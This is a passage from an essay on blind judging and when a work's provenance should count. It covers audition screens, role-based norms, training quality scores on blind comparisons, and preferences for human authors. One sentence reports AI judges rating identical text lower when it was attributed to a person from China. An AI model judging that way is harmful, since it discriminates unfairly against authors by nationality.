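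An audition screen works without anyone deciding which facts about a musician are relevant. That is a great advantage over a rule that admits only the good reasons for caring about provenance, because people disagree about which reasons are good and are poor at noticing their own prejudices. AI judges have also shown bias, giving the same text a lower rating when the prompt attributed it to a person from China. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that if most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, averaging their judgements will reproduce it. Showing those raters the author's name would give them another basis for discrimination.

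The screen hides a maker's friendship with the judge as well as the maker's nationality, which is a drawback when the friendship is a good reason to value the work. It also works imperfectly when judges can guess the source, as the newest models often can with machine-written text.

Role-based norms suggest when provenance should count. A jury for a poetry prize has to treat the entrants fairly, so it should judge blind. A person turning forty who prefers a friend's poem to a stranger's isn't running a competition, so the stranger has no grounds for complaint. A developer could likewise train the quality score on blind comparisons and add a separate term for a short list of facts that the user has asked the system to consider, such as whether a friend wrote the poem or whether the artist got paid. The author's nationality would then affect the score only if somebody put it on the list, where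 other people could see it and object.

A general preference for human authors is harder to judge. It resembles loyalty to a friend in some ways, but it can also disadvantage people who write with AI's help, some of whom have a disability or are working in their third language. A reader choosing a novel does nothing wrong by passing over these writers, but an employer who used the same preference to sort job applications would owe them a better reason.
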